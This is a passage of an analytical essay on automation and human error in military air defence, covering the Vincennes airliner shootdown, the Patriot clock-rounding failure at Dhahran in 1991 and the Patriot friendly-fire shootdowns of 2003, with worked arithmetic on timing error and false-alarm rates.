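Another explanation is that the crew looked up a track number that had been reassigned to a different aircraft. Ships number the tracks they share by data link. The Vincennes first reported the airliner as track 4474, but its computer then adopted 4131, the number the Sides had given the same aircraft. At 10:21 the British destroyer HMS Manchester transmitted 4474 as the number of a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away over the Gulf of Oman. Anyone on the Vincennes who called up 4474 after that would have read the strike aircraft's height and speed.

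Rogers favoured an explanation of this kind. In *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, Dotterway (1992) compared the witnesses' figures statistically with the system's and concluded that the results supported Rogers. On this view, the crew's main failure was confusing two aircraft, and stress mattered less than the investigators had thought.

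Fogarty's timeline gives the theory some support. An operator on the Vincennes called up track 4474 for five seconds at 10:22, when the distant aircraft was flying at 448 knots. That speed is within the 445 to 450 knots that crew members remembered and far from the airliner's 380. Fogarty found that no "crossover" of track numbers had occurred, but his finding concerned the number 4131 and does not rule out confusion over the old number, 4474.

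The height is harder to explain by a mix-up of track numbers. The distant aircraft was at 11,900 feet when the operator looked, not 7,800. The computer also dropped track 4474 forty seconds later, by 10:23:40 at the latest, and the reports reaching Rogers were still correct at 10:23:45. The mix-up could therefore account for the remembered speed, and perhaps for the descent that one sailor placed between 25 and 20 miles, but it doesn't readily explain the final reports.

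### Stress and expectation

Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and performed excellently. He wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on its data. Fogarty called in a Navy psychiatrist and a Navy physiologist, who arrived after the hearings had closed, to explain why the testimony differed from the tapes. Based on their analysis, he proposed that stress and fixation on the task had led people to distort information unconsciously. The doctors called this "scenario fulfillment", in which someone already convinced of a situation rejects or misperceives information that does not fit it.

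Crist reasoned that the coordinator could not have been reading from his console, because its readout would have shown the altitude steadily rising. The coordinator also thought the officer in charge of the ship's own air defence was inexperienced, and had begun to compensate by using every pause on the circuit to keep his superiors' attention on the aircraft. Towards the end he was reportedly yelling.

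The crew had good reason to expect that an aircraft they challenged coming out of Iran would be military. In the month before the shooting, American ships in the Gulf had challenged 150 aircraft, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were airliners. But airliners made more than 1,000 flights a week over the Gulf, so past challenges were a poor guide to what an aircraft on a civil airway was likely to be.

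Rogers had organised the watch in a way that made a mistake harder to catch. He had made Lustig responsible for the air picture, both for the ship and for the wider force, and for radio communication with headquarters. This left the ship's air-defence coordinator acting largely as a console operator. The coordinator had not completed the formal qualification for his position, and in the last two minutes he repeatedly pressed the wrong buttons when trying to assign a weapon. Lustig accepted the reports that the aircraft was descending and passed them on. Crist pointed out that the console directly in front of Lustig would have shown it climbing.

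"Scenario fulfillment" is a reasonable description of this behaviour but a weak explanation, because the term could apply to almost any misreading that agrees with what a person already believed. The record shows that the crew held the belief, that correct figures were available, and that the people passing on the wrong ones did not check them, but it cannot show what the coordinator was thinking.

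### What the crew of the Sides saw

USS Sides, about 18 miles from the Vincennes, tracked the same aircraft and reached a different judgement. Its crew saw the aircraft climbing and read a Mode III code. One sailor judged the aircraft to be an Iranian "Haj" flight, the crews' name for a regular service. A second sailor recalled this and said that he and a shipmate had told the officer directing the ship's defence, who did not remember hearing it. Another witness described growing excitement and shouting in the room about a commercial aircraft.

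The captain of the Sides noted that the aircraft was at 11,000 feet, decided that it was no threat and turned his attention to an Iranian patrol plane. He had four reasons, none of which required knowing that it was an airliner: the aircraft would not pass close to his ship, it was giving off no radar signals, F-14s had little ability to attack ships, and earlier flights of this kind had ended without incident.

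This is strong evidence that the aircraft's behaviour could be interpreted correctly at the time and that the Aegis tapes are right, but weaker evidence that the Vincennes's crew should have reached the same conclusion. The aircraft was flying straight at the Vincennes but crossing in front of the Sides, whose crew were not in a gunfight. The Sides was also a smaller ship without Aegis, so comparing the two crews cannot separate the effect of the displays from the effect of the danger. Even the calmer crew misremembered details, and their recollections of the transponder code included 6700, 6707 and 6710.

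### The case against the designers

*Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) traces the cause to the 1970s, when the electronics company RCA was developing Aegis. Matt Jaffe, an RCA systems engineer who had served on warships off Vietnam, told Ding that he had pressed for a display showing how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. His managers refused, arguing that the screen had little room, operators might be overloaded with information, and the radar's beam was too broad vertically for a reliable calculation. His supervisor added that the Navy had never asked for one.

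Ding attributes this to the way the Pentagon bought software. According to Jaffe, RCA wrote a specification, sent it to the Navy and then had one meeting of a few hours about it. The Navy's representatives were senior officers who had never operated such systems. Later tests gave crews little chance to expose the problem. Congress's General Accounting Office found that crews in Aegis trials could often deduce the direction, timing and type of an attack in advance. The office's staff did their interviews before the Vincennes shot down the airliner, so hindsight did not shape their criticism.

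The official record supports much of this. Crowe wrote that Aegis had "performed as designed", but he also recommended "additional human engineering" of its displays and asked the Navy to consider showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens. Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude on those screens and a setting to make the identification box follow a selected track automatically. Each of these design changes addresses an error the crew made. Ding adds that the software should at least have alerted operators when it changed a track's number.

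The case for a better display is strongest for the large screens, which the rest of the room could check. If the coordinator was not reading his console, as Crist believed, an arrow on it might have made no difference to him. On the large screens, the same arrow would have shown Rogers and Lustig, who had only his reports to rely on, that he was wrong.

Ding's claim about the buying process has weaker evidence. It rests heavily on one engineer's memory of a dispute some 45 years earlier, and RCA's managers considered the feature and gave technical reasons for rejecting it. Closer contact with sailors might have changed their minds, but there is no evidence in the record that it would have.

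Neither side's account fits simple automation bias. Aegis did not recommend firing, and the airliner met none of the ship's stored alert criteria. Crowe stressed that the system had never been able to identify aircraft types. The crew did rely too much on one machine reading, the stray code 1100, but after that they trusted one another's spoken reports over the system's correct figures.

### Endorsements, discipline and the research that followed

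Fogarty found no negligence or culpable conduct by anyone in the Navy and judged that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had. Crist and Crowe agreed. Crist thought the last false report that the aircraft was descending might have been pivotal, but Crowe thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles could still have attacked. Crowe placed the main responsibility on Iran, for starting the gunfight and letting an airliner fly into it.

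Crist had issued one administrative censure, a private letter. Crowe recommended withdrawing it, partly because publicity would keep the letter from staying private, and Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci withdrew it, according to the Department of Defense. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* named Lustig as the officer faulted for not verifying what he told the captain. Rogers later received the Legion of Merit, a medal for outstanding service, for his time commanding the ship.

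Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice and argued in its *Memorial* (1990) that the aircraft was on a scheduled flight inside an internationally designated corridor, which Fogarty's findings also support. The two governments settled in 1996, and the United States paid $61.8 million in compensation for the victims without admitting liability.

Fogarty had also recommended a study of how stress affects crews on ships with complex combat systems, and Crist suggested including people in battle simulations to measure the effect of overload. In 1990 the Navy began a research programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). Its training researchers developed a method in which crews review an exercise together and discuss whether they passed on information, spoke clearly and corrected each other's errors. The Navy adopted this method for training crews at sea.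 The display researchers built a prototype that plotted a track's height over time, which would have shown Flight 655 climbing, and set out the evidence for and against treating the track as a threat.

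## Dhahran, 1991: a software fault the crew could not see

At 20:32 on 25 February 1991, an Iraqi Scud ballistic missile hit a warehouse in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, that American soldiers were using as a barracks. It killed 28 of them and wounded about 100, more than any other attack on American forces in the Gulf War. No battery fired at the missile. The computer of the Patriot battery at Dhahran rejected the target before it could become a track, so better displays, which might have helped the crew of the Vincennes, would not have helped this crew.

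Six Patriot batteries guarded the airfields and seaports of Dhahran. According to the Department of Defense's *Iraq's Use of Scuds During Operation Desert Storm*, only two had this Scud in range, and one of those was out of service. The other, Alpha Battery, had been running its computer for about 100 hours without a restart. In *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), Congress's General Accounting Office (GAO) examined the tracking program down to individual machine instructions and traced the failure to that long run.

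### How the radar confirms a target

Patriot's radar begins by searching its whole beam. When it detects an object that resembles a Scud, the computer uses the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where the object will be next. It sets a "range gate" around that position and ignores all echoes outside it. If the object appears inside the gate, the computer accepts it as a Scud and keeps tracking it. If the gate is empty, the computer treats the first detection as false.

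A check of this kind is meant to keep the system from firing at false targets. In the first week of the war, stray signals from friendly radars, jammers and radios leaked into the backs of Patriot radars. Batteries fired 22 or 24 missiles at targets that did not exist, according to the Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets*. Without such a check, they would presumably have fired at more. But the check works only if the predicted position is right, which depends on the clock.

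### The clock error, worked through

The computer counted time from start-up in whole tenths of a second and multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. Its registers, which hold numbers during a calculation, were only 24 bits long. In the 1992 article *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, the computer scientist Skeel worked out how this limit affected the multiplication.

In binary, 0.1 has no last digit, just as one third has none in decimal:

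0.1 = 0.000110011001100110011001100…

The register kept 23 digits after the point and lost the rest:

0.00011001100110011001100

The smallest step that 23 binary digits can express is 1/2²³, or 1/8,388,608. One tenth equals 838,860.8 of these steps, but the register could hold only 838,860. Each tick of the clock therefore came out short by 0.8 of a step:

0.8 ÷ 8,388,608 ≈ 0.00000009537 seconds

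This is about a millionth of the tick. In 100 hours there are 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000 ticks, so the total error was:

3,600,000 × 0.00000009537 ≈ 0.3433 seconds

Multiplying by the Scud's speed turns this into a distance. GAO gives the speed as 3,750 miles per hour, or 1,676 metres a second, which makes the range gate about 575 metres out of place. GAO's own table has 687 metres:

| Hours running | Error, calculated as above (seconds) | Error in GAO's table (seconds) | Shift at 1,676 m/s (metres) | Shift in GAO's table (metres) |
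|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 0.0034 | 6 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 0.0275 | 46 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 0.0687 | 115 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 0.1648 | 276 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 0.2472 | 414 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 0.3433 | 575 | 687 |

The time errors agree in every row. The distances differ because GAO's table implies a speed of about 2,000 metres a second. GAO does not explain that speed, but it is close to six times the speed of sound, which *The Patriot Air Defense System*, an appendix to an Army history of the war, gives as the speed of Iraqi Scuds.

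The discrepancy does not affect the outcome. Army officials told GAO that Patriot cannot track a Scud once the gate has shifted by 50 percent. Israeli measurements had shown a 20 percent shift after 8 hours, so the system would reach that limit at about 20 hours, when the shift in GAO's table is 137 metres. Saǧlam (2016) calculates in *Deadly Round-Off Error* that the shift was 250 percent by 100 hours, which is five times the limit.

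It also follows that Alpha Battery had been unable to track a Scud for some 80 hours, since about midday on 22 February. The crew had little chance to discover this, because the Department of Defense lists only one attack on Dhahran in that period, by two Scuds early on 23 February. One Scud was on a harmless course and the other broke up in flight.

### Why the error did not cancel

This explanation is incomplete, because the computer predicts a missile's next position from the time between two radar pulses. If both clock readings are a third of a second slow, subtracting one from the other removes that error. For pulses a second apart, the remaining error is about a microsecond, in which a Scud travels less than two millimetres. In *Causal Analysis of the 1991 Patriot Missile System Failure*, Ladkin (2015) reports that a fellow engineer, Martyn Thomas, asked why the program used time since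 start-up at all.

Skeel found an answer in the program's history. Programmers had written it some 20 years earlier, for slower targets. When the Army sent Patriot to the Gulf, they modified it to cope with ballistic missiles, and at some point added a more accurate routine for converting clock time. About half a dozen places in the program needed the routine, but the programmers did not insert it in all of them. The computer could then subtract an inaccurate time from an accurate one. For pulses at 360,000 and 360,001 seconds, it would calculate:

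360,001 − 359,999.6567 = 1.3433 seconds

The true interval is one second, so the computer would place the gate a third of a second too far along the Scud's path.

If Skeel is right, the old rounding error was harmless until someone partly corrected it. Skeel does not name a source for the partial correction, and GAO does not mention it. But GAO's figures are hard to explain without a mismatch of this kind, because a consistent error would have cancelled out.

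### What the crew saw and could do

A Patriot operator needs a track to fire at, and the crew had none that night. *Patriot info* (Orr, 1991), a newsgroup post summarising an Aviation Week article, cites a retired officer from the Patriot project who said that the system did not display the Scud and that the crew could not engage it even after warnings by voice and data link. Saǧlam also writes that the operators saw no sign of the missile, although they were expecting it because a unit further forward had tracked it as it passed.

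The crew's battalion commander, Major Larry Hollars, watched on a monitor in an underground bunker as the Scud came within about 20 miles of the air base, and he could tell that Alpha's radar was not tracking it (The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991)). A Scud covers 20 miles in about 20 seconds.

The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, a lobby group, gives a slightly different account, in which the battery detected the missile and the operators had to decide what to do, but could not engage an unconfirmed track. That would mean a rule, as well as a blank screen, kept them from firing. The earlier versions deserve more weight because this one puts the evening attack in the early morning. All of them rely on what people said afterwards, because Alpha Battery had no data recorder.

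The battery's firing mode made no difference either. Patriot batteries began the war firing automatically. After some launched missiles at phantom targets, many changed to what the Army called manual mode. It was closer to semi-automatic, because a crew member launched the missile when "prompted by the system", as *The Patriot Air Defense System* puts it. Crews in this mode could refuse a launch but could not order one at an object the computer had rejected. The Dhahran crew had no wrong label to question, unlike the Patriot crews who shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

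Restarting the computer took only 60 to 90 seconds and would have reset its clock to zero. But a Scud was in the air for about seven minutes, and a satellite warning reached a battery with only a minute or two left. A crew that waited for the warning would have spent most or all of that time restarting. The restart could therefore work only as a routine precaution, which required the crew to know it was needed.

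The crew could not have learned from earlier engagements to distrust the computer. According to the House Committee on Governmental Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile System*, the computer recorded a "probable kill" whenever an interceptor exploded near the target's calculated position, but it could not detect whether the target was there.

### Two weeks with a known fault

The Israelis found the fault because they attached data recorders to their Patriots. American commanders also had portable recorders but would not use them because they feared the recorders might shut the system down unexpectedly.

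On 11 February the Israeli data reached the Patriot Project Office, the Army team in Huntsville, Alabama, that maintained the software. Its officials thought the Israelis were unusual in running a battery for eight hours at a stretch. They had some reason to think so, because the Army had originally meant Patriot to move every few hours around a European battlefield, and The Seattle Times reported that crews in the Gulf usually did switch the computers off briefly after several hours. But the batteries in the Gulf were mostly in fixed positions, and there is no sign that the office asked their crews how long they ran the systems.

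The office released corrected software on 16 February, five days after receiving the data. On 21 February it sent Patriot users a message warning that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and that a software change was coming, but the message did not specify a number of hours. Officials told GAO that they presumed nobody would run a battery long enough to lose a target, so more detailed guidance seemed unnecessary. They had not used the Israeli data to work out how long that was, although the calculation is simple. If 8 hours shift the gate by 20 percent, 20 hours shift it by 50 percent.

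A crew could have taken "very long" to mean a day or a month. Counting back 100 hours from the attack puts the start of Alpha Battery's run on the afternoon of 21 February, the day of the message. A warning to "restart at least every 20 hours" could therefore have reached the crew near the start of that run. It is unclear whether the actual message reached them. The Seattle Times, working from internal Army documents, wrote that operators received no alert. GAO's later account of the message is more specific, but it doesn't establish who in the field read it.

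The tapes with the new software left the United States on 23 February and arrived in Riyadh on the 24th. According to Saǧlam, they did not have the highest delivery priority. They reached Dhahran on the 26th, the day after the attack. Army officials attributed the delay to the difficulty of arranging transport in wartime.

Commanders also had reason to keep a battery running. On 16 February, while the Patriot battery at Al Jubayl, further up the coast, was shut down for maintenance, a Scud landed in the harbour there, about 500 feet from ammunition stored on a pier. With the neighbouring battery at Dhahran out of service, switching off Alpha may have seemed riskier than leaving it on to anyone who had not heard that a 90-second pause would fix the fault.

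### Whether "software problem" is the right finding

GAO stated as fact that a software problem caused the failure, while the Army's investigators wrote that the exact reason would never be known for sure and that the software was the most likely one. Shortly after the attack, one senior officer said the Scud had been tumbling and so fell outside the limits for engagement. Orr's summary mentions a Scud flying faster than normal, and tests that had failed to reproduce the conditions. Without a recording, nobody can rule out these other explanations. But a gate five times past its limit would have lost an ordinary Scud as well, so the clock error alone is enough to explain the failure.

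The term "software problem" is also fair to the crew. The House committee found no fault with the troops who operated Patriot during the war, and nothing known about Alpha Battery suggests that its crew was an exception. If the finding had been "human error", most readers would have assumed that the operators at the console made it.

It explains less well why the fault was still doing harm on 25 February, two weeks after the Army learned of it. GAO emphasized the fault itself partly because a congressman had asked whether software was involved, what the fault was and what the Army had done about it. The Army had its own reasons for a narrow description. It called the cause "an inexact computer software calculation", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two*, and its public statement in June 1991 did not mention that a restart might have prevented the failure. An internal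 memo that month did mention this, and the Associated Press obtained the memo in August.

The late tapes are the best-known part of the story, but the project office's failure to tell crews how many hours they could run the system before restarting it is harder to excuse, because sending that number required no aircraft and no new code. In the office's defence, its technicians were rewriting the software repeatedly during a war and had seen no earlier tracking failure of this kind, so they ranked the fault as minor. *Machine Failing* blames the distance between the Army's users and its software contractors, though the Army itself made the decisive wrong guess about running times. A fuller finding would name both the defective calculation and the missing restart instruction.

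Even a restart might not have saved the soldiers. The Army eventually claimed that Patriots had destroyed as many as 52 percent of the Scuds, but it had high confidence in the kills for only 25 percent of the warheads they targeted. The House committee thought the evidence was strong for only 9 percent. A restart would have given Alpha's crew a target to fire at, but their chance of stopping it would have been somewhere between one in ten and one in two.

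## Patriot in Iraq, 2003: friendly aircraft shot down

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. An American F-16 also fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to it. Patriot's computers had displayed enemy missiles where there were only friendly aircraft or nothing at all, whereas at Dhahran in 1991 the computer had discarded a real missile.

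Patriot was assigned to stop ballistic missiles in this war, according to the Defense Science Board (2005). It had no general air-defence role, but crews could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions. No Iraqi aircraft flew during the war. In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, Philip Coyle, the Pentagon's former head of weapons testing, asked why Patriots were shooting at aircraft at all. The crews thought they were shooting at missiles because their displays showed both downed aircraft as missiles, so a rule against shooting at aircraft would not have protected the pilots.

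### The Tornado

Early on 23 March, local time, the RAF bomber Tornado ZG710, the second of a pair, was returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. As it began its descent, a Patriot battery's computer misidentified it as an anti-radiation missile. The battery's crew, who were watching for ballistic missiles, saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. An IFF (identification friend or foe) query brought no reply, and they fired. The interceptor hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

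The Ministry of Defence published the findings of the RAF's Board of Inquiry in *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). The Board had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage and witness statements from both countries. It found that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, three minutes passed between the computer labelling the aircraft and the missile hitting it.

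The Ministry's summary does not name the firing mode, but it describes a crew who chose to launch the missile, which suggests semi-automatic mode. However, Hawley writes that after this shooting commanders looked for a way to let batteries "remain" in automatic mode, so this battery may already have been in it. If so, the crew had a minute to decide whether to stop a launch.

The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered the many types available worldwide, and a Tornado descending towards its base met them. The Board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. It also found the rules of engagement too weak to stop a crew from firing on a mislabelled friendly aircraft. According to The Cove, the battery was under "weapons tight", which requires a hostile identification before firing, but this did not protect the Tornado because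 the computer's label supplied that identification.

A valid reply to the battery's encrypted query, known as Mode 4, would have prevented both the label and the launch. The battery's query equipment was working. Ground crew had checked the Tornado's transponder before the engines started, and the navigator checked its switches in flight, but there is no firm evidence that the transponder answered any query during the mission. The Board thought a power failure was the most likely reason, since some power failures gave no warning in the cockpit. The airmen had a procedure for returning without IFF, but they could use it only if they knew that theirs had failed.

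The battery also lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft used. The Board counted this as a contributory factor. The missing codes may have mattered less than the Board implied, because a transponder without power might not have answered Mode 1 either.

The crew's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, so they could not see the wider air picture. The Cove notes that the other Tornado in the pair had a working transponder, and ZG710 was following the published speeds and heights for a return to base. The Board thought that a crew with the wider picture would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

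The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. This crew were fully trained, but their training covered generic threats rather than Iraqi ones and did not teach them to recognise false alarms. The Board found that if they had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting was therefore the simplest override available. But a crew who wait while a real anti-radiation missile approaches may lose their radar and their lives, and nothing on the display distinguished a real missile from a misclassified aircraft.

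The Board listed eight contributory factors, five of them on the Patriot side. The British defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame". US Central Command, which ran the war, reached a narrower finding. It said that the aircraft's transponder had failed, leading Patriot to misidentify the aircraft, and that the crew fired in "perceived self-defense" under existing rules. It found no negligence and disciplined nobody, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

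The British finding is more useful because some transponders were bound to fail in a campaign with tens of thousands of flights, so the defence needed another way to recognise friendly aircraft. The RAF fixed its own part of the problem. The head of Strike Command recommended an IFF query and reply for every aircraft after take-off, and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure.

### The F-16

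On 24 March, about 30 miles south of Najaf, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. The other battery had mistaken the Tornado for this type of missile.

Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that the crew had left the Patriot in automatic mode while they took cover, and that it identified the F-16 as hostile. Nobody was at the console to override it. The pilot had to decide within seconds and, according to the Defense Science Board, mistook the battery for an enemy one.

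Pilots already feared Patriot. One pilot quoted in *Machine Failing* said the batteries were "locking us up on a regular basis" and that pilots had no idea where the batteries were. The same pilot was relieved that nobody was hurt, but said there was now one fewer radar to target them.

### The F/A-18

After a Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. According to Hawley, batteries put their launchers on standby but left the computers in automatic mode, so the system could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. If the computer was already holding a target, however, an order to make the launchers ready was in effect an order to fire. Hawley does not date the change, so it is unclear whether the battery that locked on to the F-16 could have fired.

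Just after midnight on 2 April, two Navy F/A-18s were flying back to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk past Karbala, in central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's account of what followed. A Patriot battery mistook one jet for an Iraqi missile and told the battalion's command post, which also identified it as one. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, reported a missile too and concluded that it was heading for them, and each unit's report made the others more confident in the identification.

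Riggs (2004), a television reporter, described the second battery's display in *Blue On Blue*, relying on unnamed Army sources. Riggs had travelled with this unit, Echo Battery, but left before the shooting. The display showed a launch point in Iraq, a predicted impact on Echo's own position, and tracking by several batteries at once. The track did not look like the false missile tracks the crew had seen before. Intelligence briefings had also predicted heavy attacks with chemical warheads in this area.

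The tactical director, who was in charge at the command post, then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director meant only to prepare them. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired. The director either did not know they were in that mode or forgot under pressure. The Patriots destroyed the jet and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

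Accounts of the order differ. The Washington Post reported that the command post ordered the launch of two missiles. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, quoting the same official summary, reports that the command post ordered the battery "to launch status", which agrees better with Hawley and with Riggs's sources. If they are right, nobody made the separate decision to fire that the standby arrangement was supposed to add, and the order that led to the launch sounded like an order to prepare.

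It is also uncertain what the radars had detected. Central Command wrote that operators mistook a jet for a missile. Hawley writes that interference had created a track where there was no missile, and that when the interceptor's seeker switched on near the expected target, it found the F/A-18 instead. *Machine Failing* attributes such "ghost tracks" to Patriot radars operating close together and following the same aircraft, because the radars' pulses could produce a false missile path. This explanation draws partly on a paper that the physicist Theodore Postol called an informed guess. No data recorder in Echo's battalion was working, so investigators had no recording from the battalion to settle the question.

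The battalion already had reason to distrust its displays. Weeks earlier in Kuwait, Riggs had watched soldiers track what their screens showed as an incoming missile until an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, ran in shouting "Don't shoot!" The soldiers said they had nearly fired on a Navy F-18. A battery in Jordan had also seen false missile tracks before the invasion, but according to an internal Army report, nobody told units supporting the Marines in Kuwait about them.

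Some crews did override the computer. About 100 miles south of Echo, Alpha Battery's display changed its label for the other F/A-18 from "unknown" to ballistic missile. Riggs's sources said that Alpha's officers had orders to launch but waited to examine the flight data, and did not fire. The next day Echo's display showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. Echo had lost contact with the command post and had authority to fire, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did not fire.

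Alpha held its fire, which shows that a crew could catch the error, though Alpha was further to the rear and had more time. Echo's crew could have checked the track's speed by pressing one tab, but the interceptors launched before anyone did. If the track was a ghost, its calculated speed might not have revealed that.

The Army's board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for not aborting the interceptors in flight. Hawley considered this hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. He also doubted that the launch crew knew at the time that they had hit a jet. Central Command eventually announced that no disciplinary action was warranted. The Air Force, which controlled air defence in the war, had meanwhile withdrawn Patriot crews' authority to fire on their own, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for a crew to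 ask permission, so the restriction nearly took Patriot out of the war. No more missiles came, so it was never tested.

### The Defense Science Board's findings

From August 2003 to June 2004, the Defense Science Board's task force studied the incidents. Its full report is classified, but the published summary identifies three shortfalls.

Mode 4 IFF "performed very poorly". Training exercises had shown the same problem for years, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had pushed through a proper fix. The Army briefing described by Government Executive gives one reason: in earlier tests, so many systems had queried the aircraft transponders that the transponders became overloaded.

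The air-defence network also shared much less information than planners had assumed. Patriot batteries, Aegis ships and radar aircraft could not reliably match their tracks, so a battery could be "very much alone", with a weak link even to its own battalion.

The last shortfall was in Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software. The system was largely automatic, and operators learned to trust its software. This would suit a heavy missile attack, but in the 30 days of this war Patriot engaged ballistic missiles only nine times, while coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights. The task force called this a "4,000-to-1 friendly-to-enemy ratio" and recommended giving operators more control, with new displays, software and training to support it.

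The figures are roughly right. The Army also gives more than 41,000 flights, and 41,000 divided by nine is about 4,556. But nine is the number of missiles Patriots engaged, not the number Iraq fired. *Patriot Hype, Patriot Reality* (2003) cites an Army report that documented 23 launches, which would make the ratio about 1,800 flights per missile.

The task force also estimated that Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Multiplying 41,000 flights by its figure of 60 batteries gives 2.46 million observations, assuming every battery saw every flight once. No battery saw every flight, because each radar covers one sector, but a radar may observe the same flight many times. "Millions" is therefore only a plausible order of magnitude.

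### Why most alarms can be false

A ratio like this makes false alarms hard to avoid even with a very accurate system. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, shows by how much. An alarm here means that the computer labels something an enemy missile. The chance that an alarm is real is:

real alarms ÷ (real alarms + false alarms)

Suppose the system never misses a missile, so nine missiles produce nine real alarms. The number of false alarms is 41,000 multiplied by the chance that one friendly flight sets off an alarm. If that chance is one in 1,000, the system is right about 99.9% of friendly flights, but it still raises 41 false alarms:

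9 ÷ (9 + 41) = 0.18

The operator sees 50 alarms, of which 41 are false. The true error rate is unknown, so the table tries several.

| Chance that a friendly flight causes an alarm | False alarms in 41,000 flights | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 18% |
| 1 in 4,556 | 9 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 69% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.41 | 96% |

For 95% of alarms to be real, the error rate would have to be about one in 87,000. Counting all 23 Iraqi launches raises the figure in the second row only to 36%. Riggs reported that Patriots displayed hundreds of false missile tracks during the war. If there were 200 false tracks, about 4% of the alarms were real.

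Crews did not fire on most of these tracks. They made 11 engagements, two of them against friendly aircraft. That is only one mistake for every 20,500 friendly flights, but 18% of the engagements were mistakes.

The same arithmetic explains why a second battery's report persuaded the operators in the Karbala incident, and why it shouldn't have. With an error rate of one in 1,000, one alarm has an 18% chance of being real. If a second radar makes the same kind of error at the same rate but independently of the first, its agreement multiplies the odds by 1,000 and raises the chance of a real missile to 99.5%. But if whatever causes a false alarm on the first radar always causes one on the second, the chance stays at 18%. If it does so half the time, agreement doubles the odds and the chance rises to about 30%. For two radars affected by the same interference, the chance is near the bottom of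 the range between 18% and 99.5%.

A crew can be right to fire even when the target is probably not a missile. Suppose an unopposed missile would kill 28 people, as at Dhahran, while a mistaken shot would kill two. Firing would then save lives on average whenever the chance of a real missile exceeded 2 in 30, or about 7%. This calculation overstates the case for firing, because many missiles land where there is nobody and interceptors can miss. An alarm is also much more likely to be real during a missile attack than on average over the whole war.

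These allowances do more to excuse the crew who shot down the F/A-18 than the crew who shot down the Tornado. Anti-radiation missiles normally come from aircraft, and Iraq flew no aircraft, so practically every alarm for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile was false whatever the error rate. That crew could not have known this on the third night of the war. The planners who left worldwide criteria in the computer had more time to consider how likely an Iraqi anti-radiation missile was.

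### The Army's reply

In *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004), the U.S. Army reported that Patriots intercepted all nine ballistic missiles they engaged and "undoubtedly saved many lives". It also expressed regret for the three deaths and listed improvements, including satellite radios for battalion command posts and better identification software.

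Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information, a research group critical of missile defence, called the claim of a perfect record "a wild twisting of the facts" because Iraq had launched 23 missiles. Her objection is weak if the missiles that Patriots did not engage posed no threat. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* cites a Central Command spokesperson who said crews had left six missiles alone because of where they were going to land. The Defense Science Board found that Patriots engaged every ballistic missile that threatened an area they were defending, and that none caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

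Samson had a stronger point about the targets. Iraq fired no Scuds, and the missiles it did fire were slower and easier to hit (*Patriots* (2003)). Low-flying Iraqi cruise missiles got past the Patriots. The Defense Science Board partly accepted the argument about speed and added that the Iraqi missiles, unlike the earlier Scuds, did not break up in flight. But it thought they were still fairly demanding targets because of their short range and the need to intercept possible chemical warheads high up.

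The Army had exaggerated Patriot's success in 1991, so outside scientists wanted evidence for the nine interceptions in 2003. The Defense Science Board counted eight as successes because enough other sensors had observed them, and the ninth as a probable success. It called the missile defence "a substantial success". A U.S. Army unit claims all nine as "confirmed warhead kills" on its web page.

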